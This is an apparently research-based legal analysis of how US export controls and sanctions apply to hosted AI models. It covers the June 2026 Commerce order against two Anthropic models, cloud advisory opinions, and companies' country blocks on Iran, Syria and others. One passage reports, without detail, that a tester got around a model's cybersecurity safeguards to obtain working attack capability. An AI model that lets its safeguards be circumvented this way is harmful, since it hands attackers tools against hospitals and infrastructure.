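Even where OFAC permits a service, BIS may require an export license. For years this requirement hardly affected hosted services, because BIS did not regard the use of a program on an American server as an export. In June 2026, the Commerce Department treated the use of two Anthropic models as an export, and the company shut both down worldwide.

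### What the export rules control

The EAR apply to commodities (physical goods, such as chips), software and technology. Under ECRA, "technology" includes information needed to develop, produce or use another item, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. An engineer's instructions for building a jet engine can therefore be technology, even if the engineer only speaks them aloud.

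Sending such an item abroad is an export. Disclosing source code or controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also be an export. BIS calls the disclosure a "release" and treats it as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rule applies to anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so a company may need a license before giving one of its own engineers in the United States access to controlled source code.

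A foreign user of AI might receive any of four things, and the EAR treat them differently.

| What the user receives | Example | Position under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A copy of the trained model | Probably a controlled item if unpublished |
| Source code | The program that trains or runs the model | Software, which the deemed-export rule expressly covers |
| Output | A reply that contains working attack code | Possibly technology, if someone needs it to develop or use a controlled item |
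| Hosted access | The ability to send requests to the model | Not an export, under BIS's published opinions |

Model weights are the best fit for export controls. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the actual technology item itself". In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of certain advanced models on the control list for the first time. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally removed the entry for weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As written, the entry covered the weights but not the use of a model that stayed on its developer's servers.

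The EAR also exclude published software. That probably exempts most open-weight models, since anyone can download them. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, suggests that Anthropic could have used the same exclusion. The argument is weaker for a hosted model, which the public can use but cannot copy.

### The cloud opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

In response to questions in January 2009, BIS concluded that renting out computing power over the internet was outside the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (BIS 2009). The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. It also was not the exporter of data the customer produced, because the customer got the main benefit from that data.

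BIS warned that a provider would need a license if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. It also warned that the provider might need a license from OFAC. A session that BIS does not treat as an export can therefore still be a service to Iran that OFAC prohibits.

The second opinion, from January 2011, concerned cloud companies' foreign administrators, who may be able to see customers' controlled technology. BIS decided that employing them did not make the companies deemed exporters, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011).

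The third, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), considered programs that customers use online without downloading. It found no export of software, because the user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back. Many foreign governments could even use certain restricted encryption software this way without a license. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that this result was odd, because someone abroad who runs a photo editor on an American server uses it exactly as if it were installed at home.

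A hosted chatbot resembles the programs in the 2014 opinion, because the company supplies the program and keeps it. It is less like the service BIS considered in 2009, whose customers ran programs that the provider could not see. An AI company provides the capability and can read the requests. BIS also left a gap in 2014 when it wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context". If a reply contains controlled technical information, the company may have exported that information even though the model never moved. BIS warned in 2009 that its opinion applied only to the facts it had been given.

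### The letters of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invited AI developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a mandatory order.

The order was an is-informed letter, by which BIS tells one company that it needs a license without publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Lutnick's letter was far broader, requiring a license before Anthropic could provide its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs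 on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, adds that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, part of ECRA, provides for interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license for an item when there is an unacceptable risk of its diversion to military-intelligence uses or users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

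The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter, and the two sides later gave very different accounts of the cause. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from doing cybersecurity tasks. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way around those safeguards that gave users a working cyber weapon. Press reports named the partner as Amazon. Sacks said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that a tester had used a narrow workaround to reveal a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about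 and other public models shared. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" on that basis.

Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers complained that the ban was obstructing defensive work. Lutnick partly relented on June 26. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. That same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, which shows that officials could get a similar result without a formal order.

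On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what the company had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick warned that Commerce could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. None of the conditions concerned a user's country or nationality, although those had been the basis of the order.

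The order could also override OFAC's internet license for Iran, because part 744 of the EAR, which includes section 744.22, limits that license. If the order was valid, the license could not have covered Fable 5 during those eighteen days, even for translating a letter.

### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government in Washington on June 23. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked a judge to vacate the order and called the damage to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under both ECRA and IEEPA, and that the models and their answers were informational materials.

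Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so the judge had little left to vacate. The court does not appear to have ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion could argue that the dispute is still live because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, but a judge might prefer to wait until he does.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

Critics of the order mostly argue that a person who uses a model receives no controlled item. The Harvard Law Review essay relies on a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Someone who chats with Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

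The government could answer that a determined user can extract many of a model's capabilities through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the EAR do not treat a similar risk as a release. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Distillation is also an odd reason to cut off everyone, since it takes far more requests than ordinary users send.

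Both legal grounds also have problems. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the order applied equally to civilians elsewhere, such as a nurse in Canada. Section 4817 covers only technology that the government has "identified" through an interagency process, which the U.S. Code requires to include a public comment period. Four Members of Congress, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked Lutnick on June 18 whether Commerce had followed this process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it.

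The same section lists "informing a person that a license is required" as a kind of interim control, so Congress expected Commerce to act quickly against individual companies in some cases. This helps the government justify using a letter instead of a published rule, but it does not show that Commerce may control a technology before anyone has identified it.

The better argument for BIS's authority is based on the model's output. If a model writes working attack code, its reply may be information that someone needs to develop or use hacking tools that the EAR already control, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably makes the reply "technology". This argument avoids the debate about release, because the user plainly receives the reply, and it fits the gap BIS left in 2014. Mayer Brown also accepts that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing that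 foreign military intelligence would use the models.

However, most requests to a model have nothing to do with hacking. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous replies from harmless ones, which the company disputed. Harvard Law Review's essay adds that replies nobody has requested do not exist yet, so a ban on access restricts only potential technology. OFAC uses the same fact to nearly the opposite effect when it denies exempt status to works that are not "fully created". If the government defended the ban and also relied on OFAC's position, it would be treating future replies as existing technology under export controls but as not yet created under the sanctions exemption.

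BIS therefore has a good claim to control unpublished weights and a plausible one to control particular outputs, such as attack code. Under the present rules, its claim to control the use of a model in itself is weak. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws about technology transfers to cover mere use. Since *Loper Bright*, BIS cannot count on judges to defer to it, and it would also have to explain three contrary opinions still on its website.

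Commerce may have a sounder option that does not depend on the meaning of "export". ECRA separately directs the government to regulate what US persons do in connection with certain weapons and with foreign military, security or intelligence services. The 2009 opinion's warning about weapons work rests on such a rule, which BIS applied to cloud services even though they were not exports. A similar rule could bar an AI company from knowingly helping an Iranian intelligence agency find hacking targets. It could not support a worldwide ban, because most users have no connection to such an agency.

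### Chips in data centers

A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses remote use in another way. It requires a license to export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to a company from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or their parent company's headquarters, in one of these places. The embargoed countries include China, Iran, Cuba and North Korea.

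"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's calculating power. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common data-center model. The total includes all data centers that share work over a network. Morrison Foerster reports that data centers that already served such companies must get a license within 90 days or, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions".

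The rule regulates remote access through controls on the chips and does not declare the access itself an export. It can affect a Malaysian data center that wants to rent thousands of chips to a Chinese laboratory, because the data center's supplier needs permission to deliver them. BIS (2026) said the purpose is to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing limits on chips and servers. Using a finished model is different from renting chips. A student who uses one is not a company, and a small Iranian start-up that sends requests to a hosted model would use only a tiny fraction of the rule's threshold.

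The Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting BIS regulate remote access to items under the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power. That evidence is useful but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have. Even if the bill became law, BIS would have to establish that a particular model was an item under the EAR.

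### Whether the information exemption limits export controls

Even if an assistant's answer is exempt from sanctions as information, Commerce might still try to control it as technology. The statute contradicts the Harvard Law Review essay, which assumes that Commerce could do this and describes the Berman Amendment as a limit on IEEPA but not on the EAR.

Section 4813(b) of title 50 of the U.S. Code forbids Commerce to use ECRA to restrict the export of any item protected by section 203(b) of IEEPA, which contains the exemption for information. The only exception is for controls that depend on a presidential determination about humanitarian donations, so it doesn't affect information. Section 4817, the first of Lutnick's two grounds, repeats the limit by stating that Commerce "may not control" technology described in IEEPA's list of exemptions. Therefore, if the president can't restrict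 an AI assistant's answer under IEEPA, Commerce can't restrict it under ECRA either.

The difficulty is deciding which answers those are. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the exemption's exception for controlled exports refers to two sections of the old Export Administration Act, which Congress repealed in 2018. Congress never updated the reference.

Read literally, the exception for controlled exports no longer covers anything, because it depends on a section that has been repealed. The exemption would then protect almost any information except what the espionage laws cover. This reading is hard to accept, since ECRA itself defines technology as a kind of information and orders Commerce to control some of it. If all information were exempt, Congress would have given Commerce that power and removed it in the same act.

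Alternatively, a court could read the old references as pointing to the matching controls under ECRA. That reading would preserve controls on missile designs, but it could make the limit in section 4813(b) nearly circular, because Commerce could remove information from the exemption by controlling it for national security. A sensible court would probably look for a middle position, which might let Commerce control technical information closely connected to a listed weapon or tool while protecting general knowledge and ordinary expression. A chemistry lesson would then stay exempt, but working attack code might not.

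Section 4813(b) limits controls on the export of an "item" but does not mention controls on the activities of US persons. A ban on helping foreign intelligence services might therefore fall outside the exemption, although the First Amendment would still apply to the company's own speech.

### When a capability is worth controlling

The legal power to control a capability does not by itself justify using it. If the government formally identified frontier models as an emerging technology, section 4817 would oblige Commerce to require a license, at a minimum, for every country under a US embargo. Iranians and Cubans would be among the first to lose access, whatever they used the models for. However, Commerce need not require a license for finished products that a company generally makes available to its customers, which could include an ordinary chatbot.

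Four conditions would help to separate a capability worth controlling from one that merely sounds alarming.

1. **Serious harm.** The capability could help someone to cause many deaths, disable essential services or significantly strengthen a hostile military. ECRA uses a comparable standard for governments that support terrorism, asking whether an export could make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of the country.
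2. **Real uplift.** The model lets people do something harmful that they could not do with a search engine and ordinary software, or could do only with far more time and skill. Testers can measure this by giving the same task to people with and without the model.
3. **Few substitutes.** The user could not easily get similar help from a foreign company or an open-weight model. ECRA already tells Commerce to set up a process for judging whether comparable foreign items would make a control ineffective. The House members asked Lutnick almost the same question about other public models.
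4. **Identifiable users.** The company can tell the people it must refuse from everyone else, with few mistakes. Anthropic could not do this in June, and all its customers paid for it.

Harm and uplift are the reasons for a control, and the other two conditions determine whether it can work. A control that fails any of the four conditions is likely to hurt ordinary users more than it hurts a hostile government. The table is only a starting point, because later evidence on misuse and substitutes can change its conclusions.

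| User | Serious harm | Real uplift | Few substitutes | Identifiable users | Worth controlling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student learning chemistry | No, for textbook questions | No | No | Poorly | No |
| Journalist translating and checking a document | No | Little | No | Poorly | No |
| Start-up using a paid interface | Depends on the product | Depends on the product | Usually not | The customer, but not its users | Not for ordinary products |
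| Ministry employee drafting papers | Rarely | Little | No | Sometimes | No |
| User of a security agent | Yes | Possibly, with the best models | Uncertain | Partly | Possibly |

If the student's questions turn from acids to making a nerve agent, the potential harm is extreme, but nationality is a poor guide to who might cause it. A company should refuse such a request whether it comes from Ohio or Isfahan. The rule on weapons work already applies if the company knows what the user is doing.

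Most start-ups want to build something harmless, such as a translation app. But a paid interface lets a customer send enough requests to distill the model, a risk that free chat mostly avoids. Officials who want to prevent this can ask companies to watch for suspicious volumes and patterns of requests. That would catch an Iranian laboratory that used a company in Dubai to get around a block on Iranian addresses.

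The ministry employee's use of an assistant raises a sanctions issue more than an export-control issue. The assistant provides the same capability whether it helps a civil servant or a student with a policy paper, so any objection has to rest on who benefits, which OFAC's rules on blocked governments already address. The case is different when an employee of a military or intelligence agency wants help with an operation. A rule on the activities of US persons would fit that case better than a ban on the model.

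The security agent is the only one of the five that might meet all the conditions. An agent that finds unknown flaws and writes code to exploit them could help shut down a hospital or a power station, but it could equally help the hospital fix its systems first. In June the two sides disagreed about whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything that other public models did not, and Commerce published no tests that would settle the question.

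If such tests showed a large advantage, a list of approved users would be more practical than a list of forbidden nationalities. Lutnick's letter of June 26 used a list of approved users, so Anthropic could check whether a customer was on it without asking where each employee was born. But such lists tend to omit small organizations and independent researchers, and an Iranian hospital would have almost no chance of approval.

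Commerce could also publish its criteria. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use a temporary category on the control list, 0Y521, to set out the technical thresholds that concern it, so that every developer would know whether its model was covered. The entry should describe a function, such as writing working attacks on previously unknown software flaws, rather than a whole model. Otherwise a control meant for security agents would also prevent journalists from using the model for translation.

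## Why companies block more than sanctions require

An American company can probably let an Iranian student use a free chatbot without violating sanctions, yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all leave Iran off their lists of supported countries. They also leave out China and Russia, where no US embargo stops a student from using a chatbot. Lawyers call it overcompliance when a company refuses dealings that sanctions law permits. Some of these refusals are overcompliance, but the law requires others, and in Iran it is often hard to tell which are which.

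### Where the three companies offer service

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* lists the places where people may use the chatbot and warns that OpenAI may suspend accounts used elsewhere. OpenAI has a similar list for its programming interface. It does not publish a list of places it refuses to serve, and it gives no reason for leaving any country out of either list.

Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* does not explain its omissions either, but the company's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) attributes its regional limits to "legal, regulatory, and security risks". On a help page from the time of its Gemini 1.5 model, Google promised to expand in line with "local regulations and our AI principles". "Local regulations" could mean the law of the user's country as much as American law. None of the three companies gives screening costs or low revenue as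 a reason on these pages.

The table compares the lists as they stood in the spring and middle of 2026.

| Place | Under comprehensive US sanctions | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini programming interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, Cuba, North Korea | Yes | No | No | No |
| Syria | Not since 2025 | No | No | No |
| China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus | No | No | No | No |
| Venezuela | No | No | No | Yes |
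| Afghanistan, Myanmar | No | Yes | No | No |
| Central African Republic, DR Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Yemen | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The companies disagree about 14 countries in the table, none of which is under comprehensive sanctions. All three are subject to the same US sanctions law, so the law alone cannot explain why an Ethiopian may use ChatGPT but not Claude. The companies may have judged the same risks differently, or Anthropic, the youngest of the three, may not have done the work to open smaller markets, but its list does not show which explanation is right.

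### Required, uncertain and voluntary refusals

The law requires an American company to refuse everyone in North Korea because no license covers the service, though exempt information may be an exception. The company must also refuse most blocked persons elsewhere. In Iran, it must refuse a ministry that wants a paid plan, and it probably has to refuse a user whose agent searches for security flaws.

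In Iran and Cuba, the communications licenses probably cover private users such as students, journalists and a start-up that builds a translation app, but OFAC has not confirmed that the licenses apply to AI assistants at all. Because companies are strictly liable for violations, a cautious lawyer might advise against serving even these users. That advice would be overcompliance only if the licenses do apply, which neither OFAC nor the courts have decided.

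For the most part, US sanctions do not require companies to refuse ordinary users in Russia, China, Belarus or Venezuela. The same is true of the 13 countries that ChatGPT supports and Claude does not, and of Syria since 2025. Companies must still screen out blocked persons in these countries, as they must everywhere, and they may have sound reasons of their own not to operate there.

A country block treats all of these users alike. When OpenAI blocks every Iranian IP address, it turns away both the ministry's paid account, which it must refuse, and the chemistry student, whom it could probably serve.

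### Anthropic's ownership rule

On September 4, 2025, Anthropic began restricting customers by ownership as well as location. Its terms already barred companies in China, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ lists Russia, North Korea and Iran as other excluded countries. Some companies from these countries had continued to use Claude through subsidiaries abroad. The new rule excludes any organization controlled through ownership by an unsupported jurisdiction, wherever it operates, including entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered there.

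Anthropic cited security and competition as its reasons. Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what its employees want. A subsidiary could use Claude to build applications that serve the Chinese military. It could also train a rival model on Claude's answers and then compete with American companies. In the same announcement, Anthropic called for strong export controls, so the rule resembles a private version of a policy it wants from the government.

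Anthropic's ownership rule resembles OFAC's 50 percent rule, but it depends on where the owner has its headquarters, even if the owner is on no sanctions list. Suppose a toy maker in Shenzhen, with no links to the army, owns a design studio in Singapore. OFAC would let an American company serve the studio, but Anthropic would refuse to. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites a *Financial Times* report that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected.

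Anthropic described the danger but gave no example of a subsidiary that had passed its work to an army or intelligence service. The danger is plausible, particularly for large technology companies, but the rule is broader than the reasons for it. Read literally, the rule excludes a Kenyan company with an Ethiopian parent because Ethiopia is not on Claude's list, although nothing in the announcement concerns Ethiopia.

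### Location, phone number and payment

*The Right to Science Under Siege*, by Jafarbeklou on the international law blog Opinio Juris, describes how being in an unsupported country affects users in Iran. Repeated attempts to reach foreign services from ordinary home connections in Tehran in December 2025 ran into three kinds of obstacle.

1. **Location.** A service reads the user's internet address and refuses the connection. Gemini displayed a message that the country was not supported. NotebookLM, Google's AI research assistant, returned a "403 Forbidden" error, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, refused to connect.
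2. **Phone number.** OpenAI's site and some Google services would load, but Iran was missing from the list of countries whose numbers could verify a new account. A VPN does not solve this problem.
3. **Payment.** Iranian banks are cut off from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. A researcher who gets past the other checks may still be unable to pay.

The phone check uses a phone number as a sign of where someone lives. An Iranian with a Turkish number could pass it, and a foreigner with only an Iranian number could not, so Jafarbeklou's description of the check as exclusion by identity is too strong. The check is a poor test of nationality and does not test whether the user works for the government.

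The companies' own pages confirm much of this system. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that people who use payment methods from unlisted countries will lose access. Anthropic requires users to be physically in a supported region. If a customer's card fails, Anthropic tells them to check that the card's billing address and country of origin are supported. The checks also affect people nobody meant to exclude. According to OpenAI, a traveler may have trouble logging in from an unsupported country and may still see an error after returning home.

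The Tehran tests are one author's observations, made to support an argument. The post does not report how many attempts succeeded or failed, and an error message shows that a company refused a connection but not why. Sanctions may also have required some of the refusals. Jafarbeklou's examples include Autodesk, whose design and simulation software probably falls outside the communications license. The post also lists downloading a code library from GitHub as something foreign servers block, but this conflicts with GitHub's account of its license for Iran, and none of the published screenshots shows GitHub.

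A later report supports the finding about OpenAI. In October 2026, Iranians who opened the ChatGPT app began to see a message that their country was not supported, according to Gooya News' *اختلال دسترسی ایرانی‌ها به چت‌جی‌پی‌تی* (2026), relaying the Iranian news agency Fars. Fars said the block was old, but Iran's communications ministry had been bypassing it inside the country's network, and the workaround had apparently stopped working.

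### An illustrative calculation

Jafarbeklou argues that companies refuse everyone in Iran because distinguishing a student from a sanctioned body costs far more than the Iranian market could earn them. The calculation below shows how this could happen. Its business figures and probabilities are invented, and only the maximum penalty comes from the law.

Suppose an AI company could attract 50,000 users in Iran, of whom 500 would find a way to pay $20 a month. The company would then face these yearly amounts:

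- Subscriptions bring in 500 × $240 = $120,000.
- Computing for all 50,000 users costs $40,000.
- Screening for blocked persons and government customers costs $250,000, mostly in staff time.
- There is a 2 percent chance of an enforcement case that costs $10 million. That sum consists of 20 violations at the maximum of $377,700 each, or about $7.55 million, plus about $2.45 million in legal fees and staff time. The expected cost is 2 percent of $10 million, or $200,000.

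The expected loss is $370,000 a year ($120,000 − $40,000 − $250,000 − $200,000). A company that already blocks other countries can add Iran to its filter for almost nothing.

This example assumes a severe penalty, whereas OFAC usually starts from far less than the maximum. But even if OFAC imposed no penalty and the company paid only its own costs in the case, the company would still expect to lose about $219,000. So in this example, screening would deter the company even without the fear of a huge fine.

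Under strict liability, a company that pays for reasonable screening can still owe a penalty for serving a ministry employee it failed to notice, although OFAC may reduce the amount because the company took care. If the rule punished only carelessness, reasonable screening would protect the company from penalties.

Legal remedies change a company's calculation in different ways. A license makes the service lawful, so a case could arise only over users or features outside its terms. Jafarbeklou wants OFAC to send large technology companies comfort letters assuring them that serving Iranians will not lead to enforcement. Such a letter would also lower the chance of a case, but probably by less than a license would, because later officials could take a different view. A safe harbor protects a company that has carried out specified checks, even if a blocked person gets through. It can therefore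 reduce both the risk of a case and the amount of screening a careful company feels it needs.

| Legal position | Chance of a case each year | Screening cost | Expected yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present uncertainty | 2% | $250,000 | −$370,000 |
| Comfort letter | 1% | $250,000 | −$270,000 |
| License that clearly covers chatbots | 0.5% | $250,000 | −$220,000 |
| The same license with a safe harbor | 0.5% | $50,000 | −$20,000 |

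In this example, the company loses a little money even under the most generous option. None of the remedies makes it easier for Iranians to pay. If a working payment channel doubled the number of subscribers to 1,000, the company would earn another $120,000, and the last row would show a gain of $100,000. These results depend on the assumptions. For example, a company with a large compliance department might screen Iranian users for much less than $250,000.

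The calculation does not explain the refusal to serve China, where the market is large. Anthropic's stated reasons, security and competition, explain it better. A clearer OFAC license for chatbots in Iran would not affect that decision.

### GitHub's license for Iran

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code, is a good test of what a license can do. It blocked users in Iran in July 2019, citing US trade restrictions, and Amazon cut Iranian developers off from its cloud services the next month, according to TNW's *GitHub is back in action in Iran again after months* (2021). GitHub then asked OFAC for a specific license. On January 5, 2021, GitHub announced in *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) that it had received one covering free and paid services for individuals and organizations.

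Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive, wrote that before getting the license the company had spent two years showing how its service supported international communication and free speech, according to CRN's *GitHub to operate in Iran after green signal from US*. A start-up with no lobbyists might have given up. GitHub evidently thought General License D-1, then in force, did not cover everything it sold, perhaps because private code storage for a business is hard to describe as personal communication.

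GitHub has since matched its restrictions fairly closely to the law. Under its mid-2026 rules, it offers its cloud services to developers in Iran and Cuba. In Crimea and the occupied areas of Donetsk and Luhansk, it offers only free public code storage for personal communication, and it offers nothing in North Korea. It excludes blocked persons, certain officials and anyone acting for a sanctioned government, and lets users appeal if it flags them by mistake. It determines users' locations from sources such as internet addresses and payment history, not from nationality or ethnicity.

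This weakens the argument that a global company can only serve or block a whole country. But GitHub's license did not remove every obstacle. Outside firms process its payments, and GitHub warns that they may refuse cards from Iran. GitHub also says it needs authorization to supply Copilot, its AI coding assistant, in places including Iran and Cuba. It does not explain whether the 2021 license provides that authorization, so it is unclear whether Iranian developers who can pay to store code on GitHub may also use Copilot.

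When OFAC widened the general license in 2022, GitHub predicted that the change would "open the door for other platforms", but it did not persuade the large AI companies to serve Iranians. It is hard to know how much GitHub's license alone achieved, because GitHub differed from these companies in two ways. OFAC had reviewed GitHub's service, whereas a company relying on a general license has to judge for itself whether it qualifies. GitHub also wanted to return and had campaigned to do so, and a license can help only a company that wants to serve Iranians. Even an AI company that wanted to would struggle to follow GitHub's route now because of OFAC's presumption of denial.

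### Syria after the embargo

Syria allows a different test, because the United States removed most of the legal obstacle for everyone at once. On May 23, 2025, the Treasury issued a general license that let technology companies serve Syrians, according to EFF, a digital rights group. OFAC's *Sanctions and Export Controls Relief for Syria* (2026) gives the later steps:

- President Trump ended the sanctions program on June 30, 2025.
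- The Commerce Department removed the license requirement for mostly civilian goods, software and technology that September.
- Congress repealed a further sanctions law in December.
- The State Department removed Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism on August 24, 2026.

Some services returned to Syria soon after the embargo ended, but others took longer, which suggests that the embargo was not the only obstacle. Google reopened its advertising services there in August 2025, for the first time since 2011 (Al-Fassel, *Syria Removed from Google’s Advertising Sanctions List, Sparking Hope for Economic Growth*, 2025), and GitHub restored private and paid features (Linksvayer, *GitHub is enabling broader access for developers in Syria*). But many Syrians could not reach Google's app store without a VPN until January 2026. The Syrian communications ministry announced Gemini's arrival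 on September 9, 2026, more than fifteen months after the Treasury's license (Deeb, *Google Gemini now directly accessible in Syria without VPN*, 2026).

Gemini opened in Syria 16 days after the country's terrorism listing ended. Around the same time, some Syrians regained access to Microsoft's app store while others still found it blocked, according to The Media Line, a news agency. Microsoft gave no explanation. The timing suggests that the listing had kept companies cautious, but both companies could have been preparing for months. The listing also had legal effects. In mid-2026, GitHub still refused to send Syria the version of its software that customers run on their own machines, because the country belonged to an export-control group for state sponsors of terrorism.

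OpenAI's policy is harder to explain. Its lists of supported countries from mid-2026 leave out Syria, and Syrians were still asking for access that August. *Request to Review and Enable OpenAI Services Access for Users in Syria*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, points out that other technology companies had already updated their policies. Another thread, *OpenAI availability in Syria*, asks why the company was "still blocking devs" after the sanctions had ended. Replies suggested compliance work or a shortage of computing capacity, but these seem to be other users' guesses, not an official answer.

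American sanctions no longer required OpenAI to refuse ordinary Syrians, so its continued absence was a choice or a delay. Google's decision to offer its service in Syria shows that a large American AI company could do so. OpenAI's reason is unclear. It may have worried about the remaining export rules, or Syria may have been a low priority.

### The companies' case for caution

Launching services in a country takes work even after lawyers approve it. Syria's communications minister, Abdulsalam Haykal, said each Google service needed its own legal approval, then technical changes, testing and a gradual launch, according to Daily Sabah's *Google services start resuming in Syria after years-long ban*. He said 40 Syrians who worked at Google were helping to speed up the process. A company without such employees might reasonably start with a larger market.

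Companies also have reason to doubt that a permission will last. Mr. Sanctions' *August 24, 2026* (2026) reports that the United States began suspending general licenses for Iran on the same day it removed Syria from the terrorism list. An AI company that spent months preparing an Iranian service could lose its investment within weeks. This risk makes a small market less attractive even when serving it is clearly lawful today.

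Access Now, another digital rights group, observed in 2025 that technology companies remain wary of US law even after legal restrictions have ended. That wariness is easy to defend for Iran, where restrictions remain, but harder to defend when a company gives no reason. Jafarbeklou argues that under the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, companies should assess how their blocks affect civilians. The principles are not legally binding, but a company could follow them in part by stating, for each country it excludes, whether the obstacle is sanctions, security or the cost of opening there. Officials would then know where a clearer license might change the company's decision.

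## What blocked access does to civilians and dissidents

Iranians whom OpenAI turns away often find another way to get help with tasks such as homework or letters. Since at least 2020, civil-society groups have argued that the alternatives tend to be worse, such as Iranian services that the authorities can read or switch off, or VPNs from sellers whom nobody can check. These groups have good examples, but the harm is hard to measure. The Iranian government blocks far more of the internet than American companies do, and many users run into both kinds of block.

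### From a refused service to a watched one

The most detailed account of this harm is the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Supporting Internet Access and Security for Civil Society in Iran* (2021), a briefing from a New York advocacy group. The group argues that fear of sanctions leads American companies to refuse to serve Iranians, who then turn to services made in Iran. The state can access those services' servers, so it can read what people write and prosecute them for it. The charges can include "enmity against God", which can carry the death penalty.

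The group also thinks refusals make internet shutdowns more likely. Iran has built a domestic internet, the National Information Network, that keeps running when the government cuts the country's links to the rest of the world. As more banks, shops and families depend on services inside that network, a shutdown disrupts daily life less and does the government less harm.

In the group's best example, which concerns app stores, Apple required a phone number for the account needed to download apps from its store, and it did not accept Iranian numbers. Iranians turned to Cafe Bazaar, a local store that may not offer apps the state has blocked. According to the group, the store can also see what else is on a phone, including tools for avoiding censorship, and pass that information to the government.

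The briefing draws largely on one January 2021 conversation with Amir Rashidi, a digital security specialist at the human rights organization Miaan Group. Rashidi knows the subject well, but the group does not say how many people switched to Iranian services because an American company refused them, or how many prosecutions followed.

*The Impact of U.S. Sanctions on Internet Access in Iran*, published a few months later by the National Iranian American Council, makes a similar case. It lists Google Cloud, Amazon's cloud service, DigitalOcean and Apple's App Store among the services that had left Iran. It also describes the November 2019 protests over gas prices, when the government cut off the global internet for 10 days while hospitals, banks and local businesses stayed online.

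That episode is good evidence that a domestic network makes shutdowns cheaper, but weaker evidence against sanctions, because the government had its own reasons to build the network and spent heavily on it. American refusals probably brought the network some extra users, but nobody has shown how many.

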